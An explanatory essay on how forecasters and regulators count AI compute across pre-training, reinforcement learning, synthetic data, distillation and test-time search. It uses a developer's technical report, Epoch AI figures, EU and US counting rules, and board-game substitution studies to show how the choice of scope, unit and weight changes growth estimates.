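# Which compute to count when forecasting AI progress: reinforcement learning, test-time search, synthetic data and distillation

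## What counts as compute, and where a forecaster can draw the line

In artificial intelligence, compute means the computation used to make or run an AI system. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations, hours of specialised chip time, or money. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have tended to improve as developers trained them with more compute. Many forecasts of AI progress therefore project how much compute developers will have in a given year and infer from that what the year's models will be able to do.

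Until about 2024, a forecaster could count only the compute used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by the research institute Epoch AI. Developers now also use a lot of compute for later stages of training, for producing training data and for running finished models for longer on each question.

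Two forecasters can accept the same figures for a company's compute and still disagree about how fast it is growing. In a made-up example, a company's chips run for 100 million hours in one year and 200 million in the next. Pre-training rises from 20 million hours to 24 million, reinforcement learning (practice on scored tasks) from 2 million to 36 million, experiments from 50 million to 80 million, and serving customers from 28 million to 60 million. A forecaster who counts only pre-training will report that compute grew by a factor of 1.2, while one who also counts reinforcement learning will report a factor of 2.7. Counting all four uses gives a factor of 2.

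Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor because the company focused on scaling post-training (all training after pre-training) on a smaller model. If so, a chart of training compute would show GPT-5 as a step back.

### One model, from experiments to use

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the developer's language model Beam, which went through every stage that matters here. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that are set in training. Each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only 23.4 billion of them, and these active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic each token requires.

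Reflection first tested each proposed change to its recipe on a series of small models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and each test required its own training run. The team fitted a curve to the existing recipe's results, L = aCᵇ + c, where L is the error on held-out text, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. It used the curve to estimate how much compute the existing recipe would have needed to match the new recipe's error, relative to what the new recipe used. A ratio of 1.2 means the existing recipe would have needed 20 per cent more compute, and the team treated differences within 5 per cent as noise. None of the small models is released to users, but experiments can be the largest item in a developer's budget, as they reportedly were at OpenAI in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

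In pre-training, the chips run text through the model (the forward pass), measure the error of its predictions, work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to that error (the backward pass) and adjust the parameters. Beam's pre-training processed 23.8 trillion tokens. Only 13.7 trillion were distinct, but a repeated token takes as much arithmetic as a new one. The run used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days.

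Models also write training data, known as synthetic data. For one part of Beam's training data, models rewrote forum threads as standalone questions, answered each question afresh, and scored both the rewriting and the answer. These steps use only forward passes, but the total compute can be substantial. Epoch AI puts data generation for phi-4, an extreme case, at about 25 per cent of that model's pre-training compute budget.

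Reinforcement learning (RL) has more components. Each attempt at a task is called a rollout. In a programming task, the model writes a command, an environment (a sealed-off copy of a code repository) runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. A verifier then judges the result. Beam's programming tasks had hidden tests, and a separate judge model checked the solutions that passed for cheating. Finally, the training software updates the model with forward and backward passes over the rollout. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks on this RL campaign. The environments ran on a separate fleet of more than 20 clusters. Preparing the tasks also took compute, because agents built environments and other agents tried to get wrong solutions past the tests.

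Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Reflection trained two specialists, one for reasoning and tool use and one for conduct and safety, then distilled both into the model it released. The student generated a rollout, a teacher computed the probability of each possible next token at every position, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

When people then use the model, each request requires forward passes. A user who wants a better answer can have the model reason for longer, or make many attempts from which a program picks one. This is test-time search, and the compute used to answer any request is test-time compute.

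### Six FLOP to train on a token, two to generate one

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. In a forward pass, each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much, or about 4 FLOP, because it computes gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs, as *CWM* (2025) explains. Pre-training a model with N active parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, an approximation that goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Generating a token needs only the forward pass, about 2N FLOP.

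Pre-training a model with 10 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, so the model would have to write three billion such answers before inference had used as much compute as pre-training. Whatever the model's size, the two are equal once it has generated three times as many tokens as it trained on.

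The same rules can be used to estimate compute for the other stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8N FLOP per RL token, 2N to generate it and 6N to train on it once. Distillation like Beam's takes about 10N per token when teacher and student are the same size, since the teacher must also read each token. A learned verifier adds roughly 2 FLOP per verifier parameter for each token it reads.

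These are approximations, and they fit pre-training better than RL. They leave out the arithmetic for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention took about 2 per cent of Beam's arithmetic in pre-training, but the arithmetic it needs per token grows with the length of the text, and rollouts can be very long. The 8N figure also excludes input. Through much of Beam's RL run, the system had to process more fresh input tokens, such as the output of commands, than the model generated. The system also discards some rollouts before training because they overrun a deadline.

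### Scope and unit

Scope is the choice of activities to include. The narrowest common scope is pre-training. A wider one is the final training run, which adds the post-training of the released model. R&D compute also includes experiments and data generation, and a count of the whole fleet includes use by customers. The boundaries are less clear than these names suggest. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the usual measure as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. Read literally, this would exclude Beam's four-week RL campaign, the largest block of GPU time that Reflection reports, because the campaign trained a teacher and the final version is a student.

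Scope matters most when activities grow at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Three issues* gives growth rates of 4 to 5 times a year for pre-training compute and roughly 10 times every three to five months for the RL-heavy post-training that teaches models to reason. At those rates, an activity that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute catches up in four to seven months. Its growth then has to slow, because there is no larger pool of chips to draw on. A forecaster who widened the scope during the catch-up and extended the resulting growth rate would be treating a one-time shift as a trend.

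The unit is what a forecaster counts within that scope. FLOP and chip-hours convert into each other through utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a workload achieves. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimate training compute either by counting operations directly or by multiplying chip time by peak rate and utilisation. Both methods can be applied to Beam's pre-training. By direct count, it took 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By chip time, 6,144 GPUs with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 21.9 days, so they achieved about 13 per cent of their peak. Reflection reports 18 per cent utilisation while the job ran, and that 77 per cent of the time went to progress that it kept, which together give about 14 per cent. Using the 30 per cent default that Sevilla and colleagues recommend for large language models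 would have made the chip-time estimate more than double the direct count.

Measuring in dollars lets a forecaster include inputs that have no FLOP count, such as the RL tasks Reflection bought from vendors, which it calls expensive. But prices also change for reasons unrelated to capability, so the forecaster needs a separate assumption about what a dollar buys.

The remaining unit, capacity to generate tokens, matters for RL and for use, and it can change while the FLOP stay the same. Reflection released a version of Beam that stores most of its parameters as 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. In one test, at a speed of 50 tokens per second for each user, this version produced 1,263 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 211 for the original. Under the 2N rule, both versions need the same arithmetic per token. The gain comes from moving less data and from needing four GPUs for each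 copy of the model instead of eight. A sixfold change of this sort does not show up in H100-equivalents, because they express a fleet as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic rate.

### Why RL takes a larger share of chip-hours than of FLOP

A chip has to fetch parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. In pre-training it fetches a block of parameters and applies it to thousands of tokens at once, because the whole text already exists. In generation each token depends on the one before, so the chip can process only one new token per rollout at a time, or a handful when a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead. The chip therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory. A commenter on the forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* estimated a utilisation of about 12 per cent for a model with 250 billion active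 parameters running 200 rollouts at once on 32 Nvidia H200 chips, compared with the usual 40 per cent for pre-training. That estimate depends on assumed hardware settings, but measurements also suggest that rollouts use chips inefficiently. *RollPacker* (2025) timed RL on a 14-billion-parameter model and found that rollouts took about 70 per cent of each training step. If rollouts account for 2 of every 8 FLOP and 70 per cent of the time, the chips do arithmetic about seven times more slowly in rollouts than in the rest of the step.

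Idle chips account for part of that gap. A few rollouts run far longer than the others, and a system that waits for all of them leaves the finished GPUs idle. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that the first GPU to finish stood idle for about 76 per cent of the rollout phase. In *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), doubling the number of GPUs for rollouts made the whole process only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. Reflection avoided most of the waiting by running rollouts and updates at the same time, but this does not remove the memory limit. Its RL system still used 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs for generation for every GPU used for training.

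Counting FLOP instead of GPU-hours can substantially change RL's share of compute. Beam used about 3.2 million GPU-hours for pre-training and about 7 million for RL, so RL accounted for 69 per cent of the total. If utilisation in RL was a third of that in pre-training, roughly the commenter's ratio, RL's share of the FLOP would be 42 per cent. The choice of measure also affects growth rates. The invented company at the start of this section increased its chip-hours for pre-training and RL together by 2.7 times, but on the same utilisation assumption its FLOP grew by 1.7 times.

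### Weight

Adding pre-training and RL compute together treats a FLOP of each as equally valuable, which Epoch AI doubts. Its main example is OpenAI's o1-high, which it believes is GPT-4o with extra reasoning training that probably took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent. In Epoch AI's judgement, spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain from RL, because o1-high also reasons for longer on each question, and Epoch AI is unsure that o1 was built on GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also improved greatly, from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition, with RL compute of about a fifth of its base model's pre-training compute.

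A forecaster could give RL a weight, so that the total becomes pre-training FLOP plus w times RL FLOP. With w = 5, the invented company's calculated growth rises from 1.7 to 3.6 times. But a fixed w is unlikely to hold, because RL builds on what the model learned in pre-training. Its value therefore depends on the strength of the base model, and a small amount of RL at first may do more than a larger amount later. Another commenter on the same forum post objected to any single total for this reason, noting that models with heavy RL sat above the trend line of the earlier GPT models. Keeping two separate series removes the need for a weight, but the forecaster then needs a theory of how they combine.

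### Costs paid once, costs paid at every use, and costs counted twice

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later use, while test-time compute recurs with each task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* concludes that developers can raise spending per task only so far before the AI costs too much to be useful. How a model reaches a given level of ability therefore matters for a forecast. If longer training gets it there, every copy has the ability, but if it needs a hundred times more tokens per task, the same chips complete about a hundredth as many tasks. The type of computation doesn't determine whether a cost recurs, since RL rollouts and synthetic data are generated just as an answer to a customer is, but the developer pays for them once.

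One-off compute is easy to count more than once when several models share it. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on a teacher and 5 units on each of four students, for a total of 120. If each student's count includes the teacher, the four counts add up to 420. If the counts leave the teacher out, 5 units appear to be enough to produce each student's abilities, which no one could repeat without a teacher. A count for a single model should include its teacher, because the teacher was needed to make that model. A count for a company should include each activity once, so it should not be calculated by adding up the counts for its models.

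Beam contains several such overlaps. Its two specialists and the released student all come from one pre-training run. Rollouts from the distillation stage were later used to train the small draft model that speeds up generation. Sharing across companies complicates the count further. Phi-4 was trained on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so part of the compute behind it was never in its developer's budget.

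## What published compute figures include and leave out

Forecasters who need a growth rate for training compute usually take it from a database, often Epoch AI's list of notable models, and so adopt its choice of which compute to count. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training FLOP equally in a model's total and leaves out supporting work such as generating synthetic data.

Several widely used growth rates use that convention. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, quote compute growth of four to five times a year for notable models between 2018 and 2024. Epoch AI (2025), in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, projects that the compute used in the largest training run will grow by a factor of 4.6 a year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, find growth by a factor of 6.3 a year for 2017 to 2023, but they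 measure the combined compute of every model in the database rather than the size of a single run.

Almost all of these data come from years when pre-training made up nearly the whole sum, so forecasters could treat growth in pre-training and growth in training compute as almost interchangeable. The distinction matters now that post-training is catching up. If pre-training grew from 100 units to 450 in a year and post-training from 10 to 450, pre-training would grow 4.5 times, but Epoch AI's sum of the two would grow 8.2 times. That sum would still exclude any increase in compute for synthetic data and experiments.

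The database covers only publicly known models that meet a test of notability, such as high citation counts or a large training cost. Of at least 324 models that probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, Epoch AI classed 156 as notable. Even for notable models, the compute is often unknown. Of 70 base models from 2023, 44 had an estimate. The estimates are also rough. For 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that direct operation counts and chip-time estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Errors of that size have little effect on a trend over many years if they stay constant, but they can obscure the difference between two models.

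### Counting rules in the United States and the European Union

Governments use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, so they have written their own definitions of it. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI says it adds together pre-training and post-training compute and leaves out synthetic data generation.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose "cumulative" training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider takes on extra duties. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, extends the count to activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including synthetic data generation.

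Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers must count pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the count for a distilled model includes the FLOP that went into the original, so a student model that took little compute to train can fall under the rules because of its teacher's compute.

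Erben and colleagues wrote their report as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it does not state the Commission's position. They would count a computation if it directly updates the released model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state. Their annex builds on a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. Erben and colleagues describe the brief as a consensus among several leading developers, but say it needs additions to cover cumulative compute and newer training methods.

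| Use of compute | Epoch AI's database | US order of 2023 | EU Act and guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL rollouts | Counted, as post-training | Counted, as post-training | Fit recital 111's wording | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Left out | Left out | Counted | Left out if other models could reuse the data |
| Reward models | Left out | Left out | Recital 111 does not name them, but its wording could cover them | Training left out; scoring counted if it depends on the model in training |
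| Training a teacher | Left out | Left out | Counted for a distilled model | Left out; the teacher's forward passes are counted |
| Discarded runs | Left out | Left out | Recital 111 does not name them | Left out |
| Test-time compute after release | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

Whether a figure includes rollouts can largely determine the total. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and learning from that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Leaving out the search would make the count about 500 times too small. Erben and colleagues include the search because the games were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them.

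They exclude reusable synthetic data because a developer can store it and train a different model on it. They also doubt that anyone could consistently measure the compute used to generate it. One developer may generate 10 answers and keep the best as a training example, while another generates 100 and keeps one. These are reasonable concerns for a regulator who must treat companies alike, but a forecaster who wants to know how a company used its chips still needs to count the compute for all 100 answers.

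Beam's RL campaign, which trained only teachers, took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the earlier utilisation assumption, on top of 3.3 × 10²⁴ for pre-training. Erben and colleagues would leave the campaign out of Beam's total, but would have included it if Reflection had applied the same RL directly to the released model. Two developers could therefore do the same work and publish figures that differ by 70 per cent because one of them finished with a distillation step.

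Combining models raises a similar problem. A developer can use several trained models as the starting point for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the compute used to train the largest starting model. A model built from ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would then be recorded at 10²⁵ FLOP, although the developer used ten times that. Erben and colleagues chose this rule for practicality and acknowledge that it could let a developer hide compute. For models trained on different data and merged into a single set of parameters, they would count the compute for any shared base model once and add the rest of the training compute.

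Another EU rule applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold was hard to reach when post-training took a few per cent of the total. An RL campaign as large as Beam's, relative to pre-training, would easily exceed it.

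The EU rules are under review. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported, citing an internal note, that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold that year. By April the Commission had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amends the Act, became applicable on 27 July. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says the regulation aims to simplify implementation and reduce overlap with other laws, and also covers new guidance on general-purpose models. Anyone applying the 2025 counting rules to a particular model should check them against that guidance.

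### The case against a simple sum, and for keeping one

*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives three objections to adding up training FLOP. One is that a FLOP does not produce the same improvement at every stage, as the jump from GPT-4o to o1 suggests.

They also object that the sum leaves out work that shapes the model. To build a reward model, a developer may have to generate and process millions of responses. OpenAI researchers credited a general-purpose verifier for part of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the usual total excludes the compute behind such a verifier. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, used models to write training environments, including the tools, tasks and scoring rubrics. Counting these items would help only partly, because nobody has a good account of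 how much each contributes or how they interact.

The remaining objection is that tools can improve a model's performance after training without any more training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to external tools, and OpenAI's o3 scored higher with tools than without them.

Even so, the paper argues for keeping compute as a measure. Developers roughly decide the amount before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and it can be compared between companies. The paper also predicts that the most capable models will keep coming from the largest budgets. It says a threshold only needs to identify models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations can then establish what those models can do.

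This defence works better for regulation than for forecasting. A regulator can accept a loose relationship between compute and capability because a flagged model still goes through evaluation. A forecaster looking several years ahead has no model to evaluate, so any change in the relationship causes an error in the predicted date. Knowing budgets in advance is still useful, but only if the forecaster also has some estimate of what each part of the budget will achieve.

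### How the definition of training changes a forecast

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed the legal thresholds by the end of 2028. They start with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1 times a year. That rate is a weighted average of 6.3, from Epoch AI's database, and 3.4, from a more detailed forecast, with three times as much weight on the lower figure. They assume that developers use 40 per cent of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, serving customers and other uses.

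"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" estimates the number of models from total training compute, assuming that each year's largest run uses between 5 and 50 per cent of that year's total. In the typical case, about 90 per cent of training compute goes to models that use at least a tenth as much as the largest run. The simulation draws models of various sizes until their combined compute reaches the year's total. The median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP.

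The training share depends heavily on what counts as training. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, assigns training 90 per cent of compute in 2024 and 2025 and 70 per cent afterwards. With those shares, Kumar and Manning's median rises from 165 to 221. They suggest that GATE may include experiments in its training share, which would explain part of the gap. Changing the weights on the two growth rates, so that annual growth ranges from about 3.7 to 4.9 times, moves the median less, to between 150 and 195.

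The figure of 221 is uncertain because Kumar and Manning print the same results for a different test, in which smaller models receive more of the compute. One set is probably a copying error. The results seem to fit the test of GATE's shares better. They include 46 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, twice the 23 in the main forecast, and GATE's training share for that year is also roughly double, whereas a more extreme version of the small-model test gives 19 models. Epoch AI had found 24 such models by then, which suggests that 90 per cent is too high a share for the training of released models alone.

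Epoch AI separately forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median for the same date is 24. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI counts distinct training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3, as one model. If most progress comes from repeated RL on the same base model, such a count could stay flat while capabilities rise.

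### Whether test-time compute breaks the link

None of these totals includes the compute a model uses after release. If a developer could make up for a small training run by using more compute on each answer, training compute would be a poor guide to capability. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a direct interest in whether this is possible, because it has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training.

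In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026), a fellow with the team who wrote in his own name, grouped published benchmark results by the model's training compute and the number of tokens it generated, then compared the average scores of the best models in each group. More tokens generally raised scores, but the gains shrank and eventually stopped. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget.

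Ruiloba Portilla's clearest comparison uses a score of 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached it with about 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. He puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in inference FLOP may be smaller still, because a model with less training compute usually has fewer parameters and so uses less compute per token. If the smaller model had a third as many active parameters, it would need about five times as many inference FLOP as the larger one.

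The trade-off also varied by task. OpenAI released the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, and trained the larger with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in conversation, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla suspects that extra training matters most on hard tasks, where a weaker model has less ability to build on.

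He found diminishing returns in every half-year of releases, although newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores levelled off. This suggests that training compute still limits what longer thinking can achieve. However, the comparison is observational. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer and to benefit from better methods, which may explain part of their advantage. Distillation could bias the result the other way, because a student model with a low official count may score well thanks to a teacher whose compute isn't included.

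Ruiloba Portilla is less reassuring about developers who use long reasoning to write training data for the next model. The cost of running one broad set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes such data much cheaper to produce. He could not tell from public results whether developers were already using it to improve models. If they were, a count that excluded synthetic data would leave out much of the compute behind the improvement.

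### Logging the whole fleet by workload

Much of the difficulty with these figures comes from assigning shared compute to individual models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes tracking compute for a whole company instead. Each company would log its workloads in GPU-hours and convert different chips to a common unit such as H100-equivalents.

The log has four types of workload: R&D, external inference for customers, internal inference, and monitoring. Every entry includes the chip type and the time window. Inference entries also show whether the output is used for training, which matters when a developer trains on conversations it first generated for customers. The developer then sorts its compute into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work covers training, experiments, data generation and filtering, and the internal inference that supports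 them. Safety work that improves capabilities also counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit the boundary is hard to define and has many edge cases.

The published summary would show how much compute went to customers, safeguard classifiers, capabilities R&D, other R&D and idle chips. The idle category would include spares, downtime and new racks not yet in service. Teacher training and discarded runs would each be counted once, under capabilities R&D, so nobody would need to decide which model they belong to. Test-time compute for customers would appear in the same accounts as training.

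The main drawback for forecasters is that the capabilities category is so broad that a company could move half its pre-training compute into RL without changing the published total. The underlying log would not separate RL neatly either, because Dean and Larsen class rollouts as internal inference, alongside evaluations and the company's own coding agents. To track RL, forecasters would need the company to publish rollouts and the training updates that follow them as a separate line.

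## Theory: how far one kind of compute can replace another

To predict whether moving a million GPU-hours from pre-training to RL would make a company's next model better, a forecaster needs a substitution rate, meaning how much more of one kind of compute gives the same gain as a stated increase in another. Even a complete log of the company's GPU-hours would not be enough without this rate. Researchers usually express these rates as factors, because performance tends to rise by a similar amount each time a developer multiplies compute by ten.

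When the exchange rate between two kinds of compute is stated in multiples, an extra FLOP of one kind is worth less the more of that kind a developer already uses. Suppose a tenfold increase in RL always brings the same improvement. A developer with 100 units of pre-training and 1 unit of RL can get that improvement by adding 9 units of RL, which raises its total training compute by 9 per cent. A developer that already uses 100 units of each must add 900, which raises its total to 5.5 times the original amount.

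### Trading search for training

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured a substitution rate on Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a self-play method similar to AlphaGo Zero. Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations, and a larger tree uses more test-time compute. Jones trained every network with trees of 64 positions, or nodes, then had the networks for the 9 × 9 board play with trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

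Playing strength rose by about 500 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, for every tenfold increase in training compute, until the program played perfectly. Searching a larger tree of moves during play also increased strength. For each tenfold increase in training compute, Jones could cut test-time compute by a factor of about 15 without losing strength, down to the minimum of one node in the search tree. He had expected that improving play would take much less compute at test time than in training. He explains the tradeoff by noting that a search only has to improve the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

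*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compares five techniques and includes a new analysis of the board game Hex. When play was weak, cutting training compute tenfold required about 40 times more search compute. Near perfect play, this rate almost reversed. At perfect play the trade-off disappeared, because larger networks could not reach that level without search.

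Villalobos and Atkinson also studied AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for a coding problem. When it could submit only ten of them, about 28 times more sampling made up for a tenfold cut in training compute. If it could check every candidate, the fitted curve implied that training compute could be cut by up to 10,000 times in exchange for a millionfold increase in inference compute. They have little confidence in that figure because they extrapolated over twice the range of their data, and because extra samples eventually stopped helping on a mathematics benchmark.

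*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites both works as estimating that 100 times more training is worth roughly 1,000 times more inference. The table compares Ord's reading with the two works' own figures and also includes Ruiloba Portilla's GPQA Diamond comparison. The right-hand column is the square of the rate for a tenfold change, except in the last row.

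| Evidence | Inference that replaces 10 times more training | Inference that replaces 100 times more training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15 times | 225 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, Hex, weak play | 40 times | 1,600 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, AlphaCode with ten submissions | 28 times | 800 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond, in tokens | 14 times | 200 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, general estimate | 10 to 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |

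Jones's results do not support Ord's figure of 1,000. His rate implies 225, and his largest tree had 512 nodes, so he could not have observed a thousandfold exchange. Villalobos and Atkinson support 1,000 only as the top of their range, which they give for tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or that split into easier parts. Two of their measurements extrapolate to around 1,000, but those measurements covered only a 10- to 40-fold range of training compute.

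Jones's board-game networks were also trained differently from language models. They started from random play and learned everything through RL, with no language data or pre-training. In Hex, ten times more RL was worth 15 times more search, whereas Ord, reading OpenAI's published curves, finds that ten times more RL on a language model is worth only about three times more inference, so weak returns are not a general property of RL. Jones's training may be a better analogue of pre-training than of the RL that follows it.

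### The best split of a budget

Substitution rates also imply how a developer should divide its compute. Suppose performance is

a log T + b log R + c log I,

where T is pre-training compute, R is RL compute, I is the compute for all answers over the model's lifetime, and a, b and c are constants. A small extra amount x adds about ax/T to performance if it goes to pre-training, bx/R if it goes to RL and cx/I if it goes to inference. If a/T is larger than b/R, the developer gains by moving compute from RL to pre-training. No such move helps once a/T = b/R = c/I, so the best amounts T, R and I are in the ratio a : b : c.

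Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* proves the rule for two inputs and checks it with numbers. If ten times more training replaces 100 times more inference, training should get two-thirds of the budget. At that rate, a company that splits 300 units equally can raise training by 26 per cent and cut inference by 37 per cent without losing performance, which reduces its total to 283. If it starts with 200 units of training and 100 of inference, the same exchange raises the total to 315. The rule only requires the substitution rate to hold near the company's current allocation.

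Ord estimates that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) as inference for the same gain. He also equates 100 times more pre-training with 1,000 times more inference, so either would match 1,000,000 times more RL. These increases are two, three and six orders of magnitude, so 2a = 3c = 6b, and a : b : c is 3 : 1 : 2. The best shares are then 50 per cent for pre-training, 17 per cent for RL and 33 per cent for inference.

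These shares are illustrative arithmetic, but they do not depend much on the doubtful figure of 1,000. Using Jones's 225 instead changes them to 44, 19 and 37 per cent. It changes Ord's estimate for RL alone far more. If we double the orders of magnitude in 225, matching 100 times more pre-training takes about 50,000 times more RL, a twentieth of his million.

The same rates can combine separate growth figures into one. The invented company in the opening section increased pre-training compute 1.2 times and RL compute 18 times. At Ord's rates, an increase in RL is worth its cube root in pre-training, so the 18-fold increase is worth a 2.6-fold increase in pre-training. Multiplying that by 1.2 gives a combined increase of 3.1 times. If the company doubled its RL compute the next year, that would be worth only a 1.26-fold increase in pre-training.

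The shares apply to whatever resource is scarce. Converting FLOP into chip-hours multiplies each input by a constant, which leaves a, b and c unchanged. If chip-hours are the limit, and RL and inference run at a third of pre-training's utilisation, then a split of 50, 17 and 33 per cent in chip-hours is a split of 75, 8 and 17 per cent in FLOP.

All of this assumes that returns are logarithmic, and separable in the sense that more RL brings the same gain whatever the base model. The formula cannot hold everywhere, because it makes a model with no RL infinitely bad and lets scores rise past 100 per cent. At best it describes modest changes to the split of compute that a developer already uses. The slopes also come from few benchmarks. Ord's rate for RL rests mainly on OpenAI's curves for AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are easy to check.

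At Ord's rates, the formula gives pre-training three times as much compute as RL, but for Beam, Reflection used more than twice as many GPU-hours for RL as for pre-training. Reflection may have misjudged the balance, or RL may have been more useful for the skills it wanted than the AIME curves suggest.

### Equal spending and small models trained for longer

In 2026 Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, guessed at a simpler split, in which developers would use about a third of their compute each for pre-training, RL and serving users. He reasoned that when one quantity falls as another rises, their sum is often lowest where the two are about equal. He accepted that half for serving and a quarter for each kind of training would be just as defensible. Under the logarithmic formula, equal thirds are exactly right only if a, b and c are equal.

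Pope used this guess to estimate how much text developers train on. Serving a token takes a third of the arithmetic of training on one, but chips do it only about 30 per cent as efficiently, so the two take about the same chip time. Equal spending therefore means a model trains on about as many tokens as it later generates for users. Pope assumed that one model serves 50 million tokens per second for two months before a successor replaces it, or roughly 200 trillion tokens in total.

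Chinchilla scaling, the classic rule for sizing a model, calls for far fewer training tokens, about 20 per parameter. This ratio gives the lowest error for a given amount of training compute. For the 100 billion active parameters that Pope assumed, that is 2 trillion tokens, a hundredth of his estimate. But the rule doesn't account for compute used after pre-training. A smaller model takes less compute for every rollout and every answer, so a developer that expects to generate a lot of text should choose a smaller model and train it for longer.

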